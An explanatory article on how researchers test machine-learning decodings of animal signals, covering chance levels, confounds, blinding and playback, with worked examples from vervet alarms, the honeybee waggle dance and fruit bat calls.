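# How to check machine decoding of animal communication when there is no ground truth

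## What decoding an animal signal means, and why there is no ground truth

Animals signal to one another with calls, songs, clicks, gestures and scents. Decoding these signals means working out what information they carry and what they mean to the animals that use them. Over the past decade, biologists have increasingly turned to machine learning for this task, using computer programs that learn patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a person. Such programs can sort thousands of recorded calls by caller or situation, and some can produce artificial calls. In principle, a program could also translate a call into English, but the hard part is finding out whether the translation is right.

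When a program translates French into English, anyone who speaks both languages can check the output. Researchers call an independently known correct answer ground truth. They have none for translating sperm whale calls into English, because nobody understands both. In 2023, the University of St Andrews announced an article in Science by the biologist Christian Rutz and colleagues. The announcement, *The code breakers*, says there is "no Rosetta Stone" for animal signals, so their meaning has to come from observation and experiment. Because no real answer key is available, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) defines a program's errors by comparison with a "hypothetical ground-truth translator".

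Some facts about a call have a ground truth. *Who Called?* (2026) is a collection of 33,625 zebra finch calls from 10 birds wearing small radio transmitters, which let the researchers verify physically which bird made each call, but not what the bird meant by it.

### Four claims that reports run together

Sperm whales exchange codas, short patterned series of clicks. In the summer of 2026 several magazines covered a study of codas near ships. Whales in the eastern Caribbean, according to Bassi (2026), in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, shortened the gaps between clicks and used one click pattern more than another when vessels were around. The summary line on Baisas (2026), *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby*, was "They may be talking about you." That was presumably a joke, but it jumps over most of the work. Between a change in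 clicks and a remark about ships there are four separate claims:

1. There is a real pattern in the signal. The evidence is statistical: the pattern should be too regular to arise by luck or from the way people made and processed the recordings.
2. The pattern carries information about the caller, the listener or the situation. The evidence is prediction: someone who knows the pattern can guess these things better than someone who does not, on recordings that played no part in finding it.
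3. The animals themselves use the information. This takes an experiment in which the signal changes, everything else stays the same, and the animals behave differently.
4. The signal means what the translation says. Here the animals' behaviour has to fit the proposed translation and fail to fit its rivals.

The ship finding, if it holds up, supports the claim that codas carry some information about nearby vessels. It does not show whether other whales notice the difference, and it does not support the idea that the codas are about ships. Codas could change near ships without being about them, just as people in a noisy bar talk louder but rarely about the noise.

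Careful researchers distinguish between a signal's structure, the information it carries, and what it means to the animal. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, a 2024 study of how codas vary, explicitly limits itself to structure, "not the semantics", and identifies experiments with wild whales as the missing step. *Acoustic Features and Recognition of Distress Calls in Rhinolophus nippon*, a study of horseshoe bats, included a test with live animals. A program could determine a bat's sex, age and identity from its distress calls, and when the researchers broadcast such calls to other bats, the bats could tell them apart too. The calls therefore carry information that bats can use, but these results don't establish what a distress call means to a bat.

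### The machines and who builds them

Most programs in this field are classifiers, which sort signals by caller, listener, situation or another category. They learn to match sounds to labels from examples that people have labelled, so the categories are human ones. In Nautilus' *AI Could Help Humans Understand Animals*, the neuroecologist Yossi Yovel, whose group sorted fruit bat calls by situation, says his team could name only contexts that people recognise, such as feeding or mating, and that bats may have others.

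A generative model learns to produce new signals that resemble the recordings. Researchers can treat the features the model varies as guesses about what matters to the animals. *Listening to the Deep* (Maier, 2026) describes such a model, which Beguš, Leban and Gero trained on raw whale clicks with no labels for meaning. Realistic output is weak evidence by itself. For example, *Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation* (2026) used existing recordings and no new animal experiments, so it could not test whether animals treat the artificial calls as real.

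Finally, translators produce human language. They invite the most trust and are the hardest to check, because a program can write fluent English whether or not what it writes depends on the animal's call.

Two nonprofits get most of the attention. Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, works with more than ten partner institutions to apply machine learning and robotics to sperm whales off Dominica. Earth Species Project builds general models meant to work across many species and uses them to study particular ones. Its best-known model, NatureLM-audio, answers ordinary-language questions about a recording. According to Nautilus, it can identify the species, life stage and type of call but cannot translate a conversation among crows, so it is closer to a classifier that answers in English. University groups do much of the remaining work, often on a single species they have followed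 for years. By late 2026 no project had a general translator. That November, *Could artificial intelligence help us talk with animals one day?* (Euronews, 2026) called translation "a distant prospect". *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) appeared two weeks later. The Euronews article is more accurate about decoding meaning, but Pilcher's headline is defensible if "cracking" includes finding patterns and the information in them, where progress has been quick.

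### What it takes to beat chance

Suppose a team records 1,000 bat calls, 700 during feeding and 300 during fights. It trains a classifier on 800 of them to tell the two kinds apart by sound, then tests it on the other 200, which contain the same proportion of each kind. The team uses this held-out test because a classifier could score perfectly on its training calls by memorising them. The classifier gets 170 of the 200 right, or 85%.

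This figure should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach. Here the chance level is 70%, because a program that ignored the sound and always chose "feeding" would get 140 of the 200 right. It would be 50% only if the two categories were equally common.

Luck could still lift a score somewhat above 70%, and a permutation test measures how far. The team shuffles the labels at random among the calls, so that they no longer have anything to do with the sounds, then retrains and retests the classifier. It does this 999 times. If *b* of the *n* shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the usual estimate of the probability of such a score by luck is

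p = (b + 1) / (n + 1).

Suppose the best shuffled run reaches 75%. Then b = 0 and p = 1/1,000, so something in the recordings is correlated with the situation.

The classifier may have learned something unrelated to fighting, perhaps the voice of one aggressive male who took part in most of the fights. His voice would then be a confound, meaning that it varies with the feature of interest and could produce the result by itself. The permutation test cannot detect this, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to his voice along with everything else in the calls. A stricter held-out test can, by training the classifier on some bats and testing it on others. When the team does this, again with 70% feeding calls, the score drops to 71%. Always guessing "feeding" would score 70%, so most of the apparent success came from voice recognition.

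A classifier that scores well on new bats could still be relying on a confound that all the bats share. If bats everywhere fight near the cave entrance, it may have learned to recognize the echo there instead of the fighting calls. Testing on recordings from new places and days helps but can't rule out every confound, which is one reason to also test how the animals respond to the calls.

### Playback and the vervet monkeys

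Researchers can test what a signal means to animals with a playback experiment, in which they broadcast a recorded or synthetic signal and measure how the animals respond. The classic example is vervets, small African monkeys that give acoustically different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys on the ground tended to run up a tree after a leopard alarm, look up or run into bushes after an eagle alarm, and look down after a snake alarm. Observation alone can't show that the monkeys are responding to the call, because they might have seen the leopard themselves.

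In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) tested how monkeys responded to recorded alarm calls when no predator was around. They played the calls from a hidden loudspeaker in Amboseli National Park in Kenya and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each one. They ran 88 trials. The table covers the trials with monkeys on the ground, and counts a trial under a response if at least one monkey showed that response for longer after the call than before.

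| Alarm played | Trials | Ran into trees | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The snake result is striking, but the others are less clear-cut than the textbook version. Leopard alarms sent monkeys up trees in fewer than half the trials, and the difference from eagle alarms on that measure fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the calls alone produced different behaviour with no predator in sight.

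The team also tested a rival explanation, that the calls express only more or less fright. If so, loudness and length should matter most. But the main differences remained when the team equalised the loudness and used long and short versions of each call. The researchers also used nearly every recording only once, which guards against pseudoreplication, the mistake of treating repeated use of one stimulus or one animal as independent tests. If a recording is reused, the monkeys might be reacting to an oddity in that recording.

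Ducheminsky (2013), in *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, later repeated the playbacks in South Africa with eagle and land-predator alarms. Of 154 monkeys, 22 took evasive action appropriate to the predator, 18 took action that was not appropriate, and 114 took none. The most common first response was to look towards the loudspeaker. The groups there were nearly twice as large as at Amboseli and more spread out, and Ducheminsky suggests that a distant alarm is less urgent, which seems plausible. If so, the link between call and response depends on circumstances.

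The calls are also less distinct than they first appear. Fischer (2020), in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, reports a statistical classifier that assigned 98.7% of female alarm calls to the right predator. When her group added similar-sounding calls from fights between monkeys, accuracy fell to 71.4%. A classifier's score therefore depends heavily on the set of alternatives.

Biologists called the vervet alarms "functionally referential" because a particular kind of event sets off each call, and listeners respond suitably to playbacks even when the event is absent. Fischer thinks the term has misled people. She argues that the calls have natural meaning, in the way that smoke means fire. Her group flew a drone over green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, and in the following days played them only its sound. The monkeys scanned the sky because they had learned what the sound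 predicts, even though it is not a word.

### Clever Hans and the need for blinding

The people who run playback experiments can influence the results. The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who by 1904 was famous for answering questions about arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. His owner, Mr. von Osten, seems to have sincerely believed in him. When a questioner did not know the answer and Hans got it wrong, his admirers said the horse had lost respect for the questioner because he was ignorant.

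In *The Horse of Mr. von Osten*, Pfungst describes how he tested this by showing Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans answered correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that fatigue could not explain the difference. In a separate experiment, he put large blinders on Hans, who was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the correct number.

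The remedy is blinding, which means that the people who handle the animals or score their behaviour do not know which answer would count as correct. In *Vocal usage learning and vocal comprehension learning in harbor seals*, the experimenter listened to white noise over headphones while a loudspeaker played each sound to the seal, and so could not cue the seal. Hans also illustrates confounds. His answers were often correct and carried information, but that information came from the questioner.

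### Rival translations that fit the same behaviour

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even if every experiment goes well, the evidence may still fit more than one translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example, in which a linguist meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then checks by pointing at other things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. But a second linguist has written down "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of one, so every yes and every no fits both translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, which is a stronger claim than saying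 we can never find out.

Quine's indeterminacy of translation should worry biologists very little if they only want to predict what vervets will do on hearing a call. His rival translations agree, by construction, about all the behaviour they lead anyone to expect, so a biologist can use either. In a passage reprinted in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), Quine wrote of "better and worse manuals rather than flatly right and wrong ones", and judged them partly by how well they let people predict one another's reactions. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* adds that indeterminacy comes in degrees, and that the degree is probably not very high between human languages.

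Many disagreements over how to translate animal calls are ordinary scientific ones that more experiments can reduce. "I am very frightened" and "leopard" lead to different expectations about loud and quiet calls, which the Amboseli team could test. "Leopard" and "climb" should also lead to different expectations for a monkey that is already safe or has no tree. Quine's indeterminacy remains only for pairs such as "leopard" and "undetached leopard part". It is a reason not to present a single English sentence as the one correct translation of a call, but it does not affect the claims about pattern, information and use.

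A related but more practical difficulty is deciding which meanings are plausible. Observation cannot separate meanings that always occur together, but *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows that learners can cope if they rank some candidate meanings as more plausible than others. Quine's linguist does this by imagining himself in the speaker's place and presuming that the speaker's mind is much like his own. That presumption is reasonable for another human and may still be fair for a monkey looking out for leopards. For sperm whales, which navigate by echolocation, it is much harder to say which meanings are plausible.

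## The honeybee dance: a decoding confirmed by where the bees flew

A honeybee that has found good food often dances when she returns to the hive. On the vertical comb, in the dark, she runs forward a short way while waggling her body from side to side. She circles back to her starting point, repeats the run, and circles back on the other side, tracing a squat figure of eight. Other bees follow close behind her. Biologists call this the waggle dance, and they can work out from it where the food is. If they read a dance as "food 400 metres to the south-east", they can go there and look, which is about as close to ground truth as the study of animal signals gets.

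Finding flowers at the spot decoded from a dance would support the key, but it would not show that other bees use the dance to find them. Researchers took much longer to establish that they do.

### The code, and an early mistake

Visscher (2003) explains the rule for direction in *Dance Language*, an encyclopedia article. Straight up on the comb stands for the sun's azimuth, the compass bearing of the point on the horizon beneath the sun. A bee that flew straight towards the sun to reach the food waggles straight up. If she flew directly away from the sun, she waggles straight down, and if the food lay 35° to the right of the sun, she waggles 35° to the right of vertical. The longer the flight, the longer each waggle run lasts.

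Karl von Frisch, the zoologist who decoded the honeybee dance, first got it wrong. In 1919, in a small walled garden in Munich, he began marking bees with paint as they drank his sugar syrup. Those bees danced in circles without waggling, while the bees that waggled often had pollen on their legs. He concluded that round dances meant nectar and waggle dances meant pollen, and the error lasted 25 years. In 1944 and 1945, after leaving the city because of the war, he fed bees syrup much farther from the hive and saw them waggle for that too. The dance did correlate with the kind of food in the garden, but the kind of food was confounded with distance from the hive.

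### From a dance to a point on the map

To convert waggle time into metres, researchers calibrate it by training bees to visit feeders at known distances and timing their dances. The relationship is roughly linear from under 100 metres to over a kilometre, according to the review *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* (2025), but its slope varies between environments.

For a worked example, take two figures from Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*. In the natural dances they used as a reference, bees waggled for an average of 440 milliseconds per run for a feeder 230 metres away. For feeders at 200 metres they programmed a robot to waggle for 411 milliseconds. So around these distances an extra millisecond means about an extra metre. Now suppose that a bee's waggle runs last 640 milliseconds on average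 and point 60° to the left of vertical, at a time of morning when the sun's azimuth is 120°, roughly east-south-east. Then:

distance ≈ 230 + (640 − 440) = 430 m

bearing = 120° − 60° = 60°

metres east of the hive = 430 × sin 60° ≈ 372

metres north of the hive = 430 × cos 60° = 215

When the sun has moved to 135°, a bee dancing for the same flowers should waggle 75° to the left. *Machine learning reveals the waggle drift's role* (2023) notes that bees do rotate their dances this way. This is good evidence for the code because the code predicts how the dance for a single place changes through the day.

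Timing a single run gives only a rough estimate of distance. The 440-millisecond figure from the reference dances has a standard deviation of 160 milliseconds, so a person who timed one run could easily misjudge the distance by 160 metres. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds.

Bees judge distance by how much the scenery moves past their eyes, so even a perfect average would not quite measure metres. Kate Wong reported in *Scientific American* that Harald Esch and colleagues had bees fly through a tunnel whose close walls increased this image motion, and the bees' dances then gave the wrong distance. A recruit that sets off in the same direction as the dancer passes the same scenery, so the error normally cancels out. The translation "430 metres" is therefore accurate enough for a person with a map.

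Von Frisch had thought that bees measured distance by the energy they used. Headwinds, uphill flights and added weights all take more energy, and all made bees dance as if the food were further away. But they also changed how high the bees flew, and a bee close to the ground sees the landscape go by faster. When later researchers trained bees to feeders at different heights, those that flew higher signalled a shorter distance even though they had used more energy. Visscher concludes that an experiment can reject some wrong hypotheses and still lead people to accept another, if that one makes the same predictions as an alternative nobody considered.

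### The objection from smell

Von Frisch had shown that smell matters a great deal to foraging bees. His Nobel lecture, *Decoding the Language of the Bee*, describes two groups from one hive, one collecting from linden blossoms and the other from robinias. After a break in feeding, bees coming back from the linden roused only the linden group.

The American biologist Adrian Wenner went much further in 1967, when he launched a long challenge to the dance language, as Munz recounts in *The Bee Battles* (2005). He and his collaborators argued that recruits find food by odour alone. They accepted that the dance correlates with the location of the food, but denied that other bees use that correlation.

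They mainly criticized the design of von Frisch's experiments. He fed marked bees at one station, set out other scented stations around it, and counted the newcomers at each. Most newcomers arrived at or near the feeding station, as the dance theory predicted. But the feeding station tended to lie near the centre of the array, where bees searching by smell might gather anyway. The psychologist Dominic Massaro, reviewing Wenner and Wells's *Anatomy of a Controversy* (1990), adds that the sight, sound and scent of the experienced bees at the feeding station could have attracted newcomers. Repeating the experiment could not settle the matter, because both theories predicted the same arrivals.

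When Wenner and Wells put visual and odour markers at the control stations, recruits stopped preferring the feeding station. Recruits also took far longer to arrive than experienced foragers, which is odd if recruits fly directly to a known spot. In von Frisch's data, recruits were more accurate than the imprecise dances should have allowed, so they must have used other cues too.

Massaro thinks that bees dancing out a location doesn't prove that other bees use it, because information can be present in a behaviour as a by-product. Crickets chirp at a rate that depends on the temperature, but that doesn't mean they chirp to inform each other about the weather. Some moths tremble after landing, and tremble for longer after a longer flight, but nobody has proposed that this is a message to other moths.

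The smell theory was partly right, though it was eventually rejected, but its evidence did not rule out the dance. Wenner and Johnson worked at fairly short distances with strong odours, conditions that should favour smell. Slow arrivals would also be expected if recruits followed the dance to roughly the right area and then searched by smell. One of von Frisch's older results was also hard to explain by smell alone. When he laid a hive on its side, the dancers lost gravity as a reference and danced in disordered directions. The recruits then searched in a less orderly way too, though the smells had not changed.

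The dispute had mostly ended by 1973, when von Frisch received a Nobel Prize and Wenner withdrew from active bee research. The experiments that best distinguish the two theories came later.

### Sending recruits to the wrong place

Testing the theories against each other required a dance that pointed to one place while the smell of the food led to another. James Gould arranged this in the 1970s. Bees normally dance relative to straight up, but if a bright light shines on the comb, they treat it as the sun and dance relative to it. Bees also have three small simple eyes, called ocelli, on top of the head, and painting over these makes them less sensitive to light. Gould painted the ocelli of the dancers, so they kept using "up" as their reference, while the unpainted followers used the lamp.

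Suppose the lamp stands 90° to the right of vertical and the feeder lies 35° to the right of the sun. The painted dancer waggles 35° to the right of vertical. A follower that takes the lamp for the sun reads the same run as pointing 55° to the left of the sun. It should then search 90° away from the real feeder, in a place the dancer has never visited and whose smell she cannot be carrying. A recruit relying on odour should go to the real feeder. According to Visscher, Gould's recruits searched mainly in the direction the altered dance predicted.

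This is a much better test than counting arrivals at the true feeder, because the theories predict different outcomes and the experimenter can choose the wrong place in advance. Massaro still called the dance language "a hypothesis, not a fact", and complained that critics had already attacked the crucial experiment its supporters relied on. One limitation is that the dancers were live bees, which had been to a real feeder and brought back its scent.

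Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues (1992), in *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model*, built a brass bee that, unlike a real dancer, had not visited a food source. They covered it with beeswax and left it in the hive for 12 hours to pick up the colony's odour, since the bees were otherwise liable to attack it. Its wings were a piece of razor blade that vibrated to reproduce the dancer's buzz. A computer moved the model through the dance and corrected the angle for the sun every three minutes. The model periodically stopped to release a drop of scented sugar water. This was in effect a playback experiment with movement added.

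To test direction, the team put eight baits in a circle around the hive, each 370 metres away and watched by an observer. All the baits had the same scent and none offered food. On two consecutive days with the same wind direction, the team programmed dances that pointed to baits 90° apart. About 80% of the bees counted were at the bait indicated by the dance, compared with 12.5% if they had spread evenly. When the programmed direction changed, the bees went to the new bait, which is very hard to explain by smell.

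The results for distance were weaker. With seven baits in a line from 100 to 1,500 metres, most bees searched close to the hive whatever distance the model signalled. When it signalled 1,500 metres, 20% and 36% of the bees in two experiments appeared at the three furthest baits, compared with 4% and 7% when it signalled 250 metres. The team suspected that the model had given conflicting distance signals, because it always buzzed at 280 hertz, whereas live dancers seem to buzz at a lower pitch for distant food.

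The researchers also used the machine to test parts of the dance separately. When they gave the waggle run the duration for one distance and the return run the duration for another, the bees searched at the distance indicated by the waggle run. In another version, they moved the waggle run to the return part of the figure of eight, so that it pointed the opposite way from the dance path as a whole. About half the bees searched in the direction of the waggling and fewer than a tenth in the direction of the path, though a third repetition was not statistically significant. Experiments like these identify which part of the movement matters, in addition to showing that the bees get something from the dance.

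Visscher calls the robot results conclusive, which seems fair for direction, but the experiments had weaknesses. The two main direction tests counted only 55 bees, and because the team neither caught nor marked them, the same bee could be counted twice. Treating them as 55 independent tests would risk pseudoreplication. In the paper, the team did not report whether the observers knew which bait the dance pointed to. The robot also recruited only a fifth to a tenth as many bees as a live dancer does. Landgraf and colleagues later objected that Michelsen's team had not filmed the bees following the robot, and that scent at the baits might have guided the recruits. Scent can't explain why most of the bees chose the right bait out of eight that smelled the same, though it could well explain how they found a bait once they were nearby.

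### Following the recruits by radar

Counting bees at baits doesn't show the routes they flew. Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, recorded those routes with harmonic radar, which picks up a tiny transponder fixed to a bee's back. They caught recruits as they left the hive, attached the transponders, and released some of the bees at the hive and others at a different spot.

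The displaced bees provided the stronger test. If they were homing in on a smell, they should correct for the move and head for the feeder. Bees following the dance should instead fly the same course from the wrong starting point and end up where the feeder would have been if the hive had moved with them. The displaced recruits flew to the latter spot, an empty piece of ground they could have located only from the dance.

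The dance could still be either a flying instruction ("go this far in that direction") or an indication of a place ("the food is there"). A bee leaving from the hive would fly to the same spot either way. Werner, Gallistel, Menzel and colleagues (2023) separated the two by releasing recruits at distant sites within territory the bees knew. The recruits first flew straight in roughly the danced compass direction, as if following an instruction, but their searches then shifted towards the real location of the food. The team concluded that recruits get both an instruction and a location from the dance. On its own, the shift towards the food would be compatible with the smell theory, but the initial flight in the danced direction is not.

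It is still hard to say how precise the dance is for the bees themselves. Early work portrayed it as precise enough to lead a recruit to the food, and in one study recruits arrived within 15° either side of the advertised feeder. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025) points out that recruits probably also use scents, other bees and their knowledge of the landscape. Their accuracy on arrival therefore does not show how accurate the dance is. Wenner had made a version of this argument all along.

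### Programs that read the dance and a robot that performs it

Decoding dances by hand is slow. *Automatic detection and decoding of honey bee waggle dances* (Wario, Wild and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that finds dances on camera, measures them and maps the locations they indicate in real time. It detected dances with 90.07% accuracy. Its error in the waggle run's angle averaged −2.92°, with a spread of 7.37°, which the team describes as well within the range of human error. In the worked example above, an error of 7.37° would shift the food's estimated location about 56 metres to one side.

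Those figures concern how well the program measures a movement. To test the whole chain from video to map, the team trained a group of bees to visit an artificial feeder and had the system decode all the dances in the colony. Since the researchers knew where the feeder was, they could check whether the locations plotted from the dances were near it. Few other programs for reading animal signals can be tested this way. But the program's makers built in von Frisch's rules rather than having it discover them, and the evidence that bees use those rules came from the experiments with lamps, models and radar.

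Landgraf and colleagues revisited that evidence with a better robot, RoboBee, in a field in Germany in 2011. They trained bees to two feeders, A and B, each 200 metres from the hive, and then removed both. RoboBee danced for A, for B or for a third place, C, where there had never been a feeder. Over 13 days the team filmed 80 instances of bees following the robot for at least three waggle runs in a row. All 80 occurred on 8 of those days. Only six of these followers carried number tags, and the radar tracked four of the six. The table shows their flights and the number of waggle runs each bee had followed that day before setting out.

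| Bee | Feeders it knew | Robot pointed to | Runs followed | Where it flew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ng62 | A | B | 31 | B, then A |
| ng71 | B | C | 47 | Between B and C at first, then B |
| ny18, first flight | A and B | A | A few, with little interest | B |
| ny18, second flight | A and B | A | 14 | A |
| ny18, third flight | A and B | B | 29 | B, then A |
| ny47, three flights | A | B or C | 3, then none | A each time |

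As the dance theory predicts, bees that paid attention to the robot tended to fly where it pointed, and the one that mostly ignored it went back to her usual feeder. But there were only four bees, and Landgraf and colleagues call the evidence "anecdotal in numbers". Some of the flights also have other explanations. Bee ny18 knew both feeders and had just found nothing at A, so she might have tried B next without the robot's dance. The bees also chose whether to follow the robot, and those that followed it closely may differ from the rest in other ways. The flight of ng62 is the most convincing because she went first to a place where she had never fed.

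In April 2026, Kedia, Messerich and Landgraf, in *COMB*, presented an open robotic platform that other laboratories can adapt for experiments inside the hive. They wrote that bees still follow robot dances inconsistently. A bee ignoring a robot is weak evidence about the code, because the robot may smell wrong or lack a cue that live dancers provide.

### Why this case is easier than most

The waggle dance indicates a location, which researchers can measure with a map and a compass. Two numbers, a direction and a distance, describe that location, so a wrong decoding is easy to detect. Researchers can also choose the right answer in advance by moving a dish of syrup, then watch many bees dance for it, many times each. With most animal calls, researchers have to wait for the relevant event and then argue about what it was.

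The listeners' response is also unusually informative. When a bee flies several hundred metres on a particular bearing, researchers can compare both the distance and the direction with the dance, and she is very unlikely to match both by luck. A vervet monkey's response to an alarm call is harder to interpret, because a monkey that looks up might be looking for an eagle or might just be startled.

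Watching the bees is the only easy part of these experiments. Michelsen's team needed eight or nine people for each experiment and could usually run only one a day. The work for their paper took 14 weeks over three years.

Other parts of the same dance are harder to decode. Bees that have found richer food make shorter return runs, so they fit more waggle runs into a minute. This rate is easy to measure and carries information about food quality, but Michelsen and colleagues noted in 1992 that nobody had yet shown that it works as a signal to the followers. A recruit that has learned the direction of the food flies that way, but it is much less obvious what she should do differently on learning that the food is excellent, or what an experimenter should look for.

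## Fruit bat calls: predicting caller, situation and outcome from sound

Researchers can film bats, note who called to whom and why, and then test whether a program can predict the same facts from the sound alone. *Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior* (Prat, Taub and Yovel, 2016) did this with Egyptian fruit bats.

These bats roost in crowded, dark colonies, where nearly all the calls they make to one another come from squabbles between two bats over food, a perch or an unwanted mating attempt. The calls sound much alike to people, and researchers often put such calls into a single "aggressive" category.

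### Seventy-five days of quarrels

The team kept 22 bats in two soundproofed cages for 75 days and recorded them continuously with microphones and infrared cameras. The recordings captured 162,376 vocalisations, each a string of syllables. Trained students watched the matching videos and noted which bat called, which bat it addressed, what the quarrel was about and what happened next. They identified the caller by its mouth movements and discarded any recording they were unsure about, which is the main reason the analysis excluded about 90% of the vocalisations. It covered 14,863 vocalisations from seven adult females.

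The students' labels serve as ground truth for the circumstances of each call, though not for its meaning. The labels seem accurate. In *An annotated dataset of Egyptian fruit bat vocalizations across varying contexts*, Prat, Taub and colleagues (2017) rechecked 435 randomly chosen recordings from the larger collection and found mistakes or remaining doubts in 2.1% of the labels for caller, 2.1% for addressee and 4% for situation.

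The team adapted a method that engineers use to recognise human speakers. The program cut each call into overlapping slices of 20 milliseconds and measured how the energy in each slice was spread over low and high pitches. It built a statistical model of the typical slices for each category, such as "quarrel over food", and assigned each new call to the category whose model fitted best. The program ignored the order of the slices, so it did not use rhythm.

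### Balanced accuracy and the results

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always guessing the commonest category. It is the share of calls that the program gets right within each category, averaged over the categories:

balanced accuracy = (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_K/n_K) / K

Here K is the number of categories, n₁ is the number of calls in the first category, and c₁ is how many of those the program gets right. In the earlier example of feeding and fighting calls, a program that always answered "feeding" would score 50% instead of 70%. The chance level is 1/K, however common or rare each category is.

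| What the program predicted | Categories | Chance level | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | 7 | 14% | 71% |
| Caller, in a larger set of bats | 15 | 7% | 56% |
| Situation (food, mating, perch, sleeping cluster) | 4 | 25% | 61% |
| Addressee, for the caller with the most recordings | 3 | 33% | 50% |
| Sex of the addressee | 2 | 50% | 64% |
| Outcome (the bats parted or stayed together) | 2 | 50% | 62% |
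| Outcome, including which bat left | 4 | 25% | 41% |

The team ran permutation tests with 100 shuffles each for the main results and reported p < 0.01. But a small p-value doesn't mean that an effect is large. The program was very good at telling callers apart but predicted the outcome only modestly better than a coin toss.

The addressee result is the most surprising because it suggests that a bat calls differently to different individuals. The team tested each caller separately, so the program could not succeed just by recognising who was calling. Part of the difference was between calls to males and calls to females, but when the researchers left the males out, the program still beat chance for all but one caller. Prat and colleagues did not run playback experiments here, though elephant researchers have used them to follow up a similar classifier result.

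### Ruling out easier explanations

The team classified the situation for each caller separately to check that the program was not just recognising voices. If it had been, the score should have fallen to about 25%, but it rose to an average of 75%.

A bat quarrelling over food may have fruit in its mouth, which could change the sound directly. So the team repeated the analysis using only feeding quarrels in which they could verify that the caller had no food in its mouth, and got a balanced accuracy of 64%. They also predicted the addressee and the outcome for single callers in single situations, to check that these weaker results were not by-products of the stronger ones. The predictions beat chance in 12 of 14 cases for the addressee and 12 of 13 for the outcome.

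The two cages had different microphones, which might have helped the program identify the caller. But if the program had identified the cage perfectly from the sound and then guessed among the females in it, its balanced accuracy would have been 2/7, or 29%, far short of 71%.

The held-out test was rather lenient, though. The team left out one vocalisation at a time and trained the program on all the others, so the training data always included other calls by the same bat, some perhaps from the same night or even the same quarrel. It remains unclear whether the program could recognise a food quarrel from the calls of a bat that was not in its training data. Scores were higher for single callers, so each female may protest partly in her own way.

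The horseshoe bat study, *Acoustic Features and Recognition of Distress Calls in Rhinolophus nippon*, has a more serious version of this problem. The researchers divided their data by syllable, so syllables from one bat could end up in both the training set and the test set. A program could then get a bat's sex right by recognising the voice of a bat it had already learned to label "female". The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected their accuracy figures, which were 67% for sex and over 85% for age. The bats' success in playback is good evidence that the differences are real, but it doesn't show how well the program would do on new bats.

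### When the background gives the answer away

A classifier can also succeed by using sounds that the animal did not make. A male chiffchaff, a small songbird, sings in his own territory, so recordings of him also contain the background sounds there. A program trained to recognise him may learn to recognise the place instead. Many earlier studies made all their recordings of each bird within a few hours, so the background had little time to change.

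In *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals* (2018), Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues developed ways to detect this confound and tried them on chiffchaffs, tree pipits and little owls. They kept the stretches of recording in which the bird is silent, which researchers usually discard. They trained a classifier on the songs, then tested whether it could identify the bird from the silent stretches alone.

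The score is how often the classifier ranks a random clip of the right bird above a random clip of another, so guessing gives 50%. For chiffchaffs, the classifier scored close to 70% on stretches of recording where the bird was silent. The training and test recordings were only a day apart. For tree pipits, whose training and test recordings were weeks apart, the score was at chance.

The team also mixed each test song with background sound from a different bird's territory. The original background remains in the recording, so this is not a full swap. A classifier that relies on the song should be largely unaffected, while one that relies on the background should become less accurate or identify the singer as the bird whose territory supplied the added sound. Performance dropped sharply only for chiffchaffs recorded within a single year.

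Stowell and colleagues also used the same manipulation as a remedy, mixing every training song with background from each of the other birds' territories so that the background no longer reliably indicated the singer. With this training and a better way of representing the sounds, the added noise no longer caused the sharp drop.

Testing on recordings from another year is stricter, but the results can be harder to interpret. The chiffchaff score fell from above 85% within a year to around 60% across years. A change in the background could explain some of that drop, but chiffchaffs also change much of their song between years, so even a classifier that had learned only the song would do worse.

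Prat and colleagues ran a version of the silence test, checking that recordings without calls could not reproduce their results, so background noise is an unlikely explanation. This check can't rule out echoes, which occur only when a bat calls. The colony cages had separate compartments for roosting and foraging, so quarrels over food and sleeping places probably happened in different spots, where echoes could differ. Foam on the walls reduced echoes and the team corrected for differences between microphones, so any effect was probably small. Playing the same recorded calls in both compartments and checking whether the program classified them differently would have tested this directly.

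### What a listening bat could know

Prat and colleagues describe their finding as "potential knowledge", meaning what a listener could extract from the sound. They did not test whether bats extract it. Predicting the outcome doesn't show that they do, even though the outcome depends partly on what the other bat does. An angry bat might both call harshly and refuse to move, so the program could predict that she will stay even if her opponent ignored the call.

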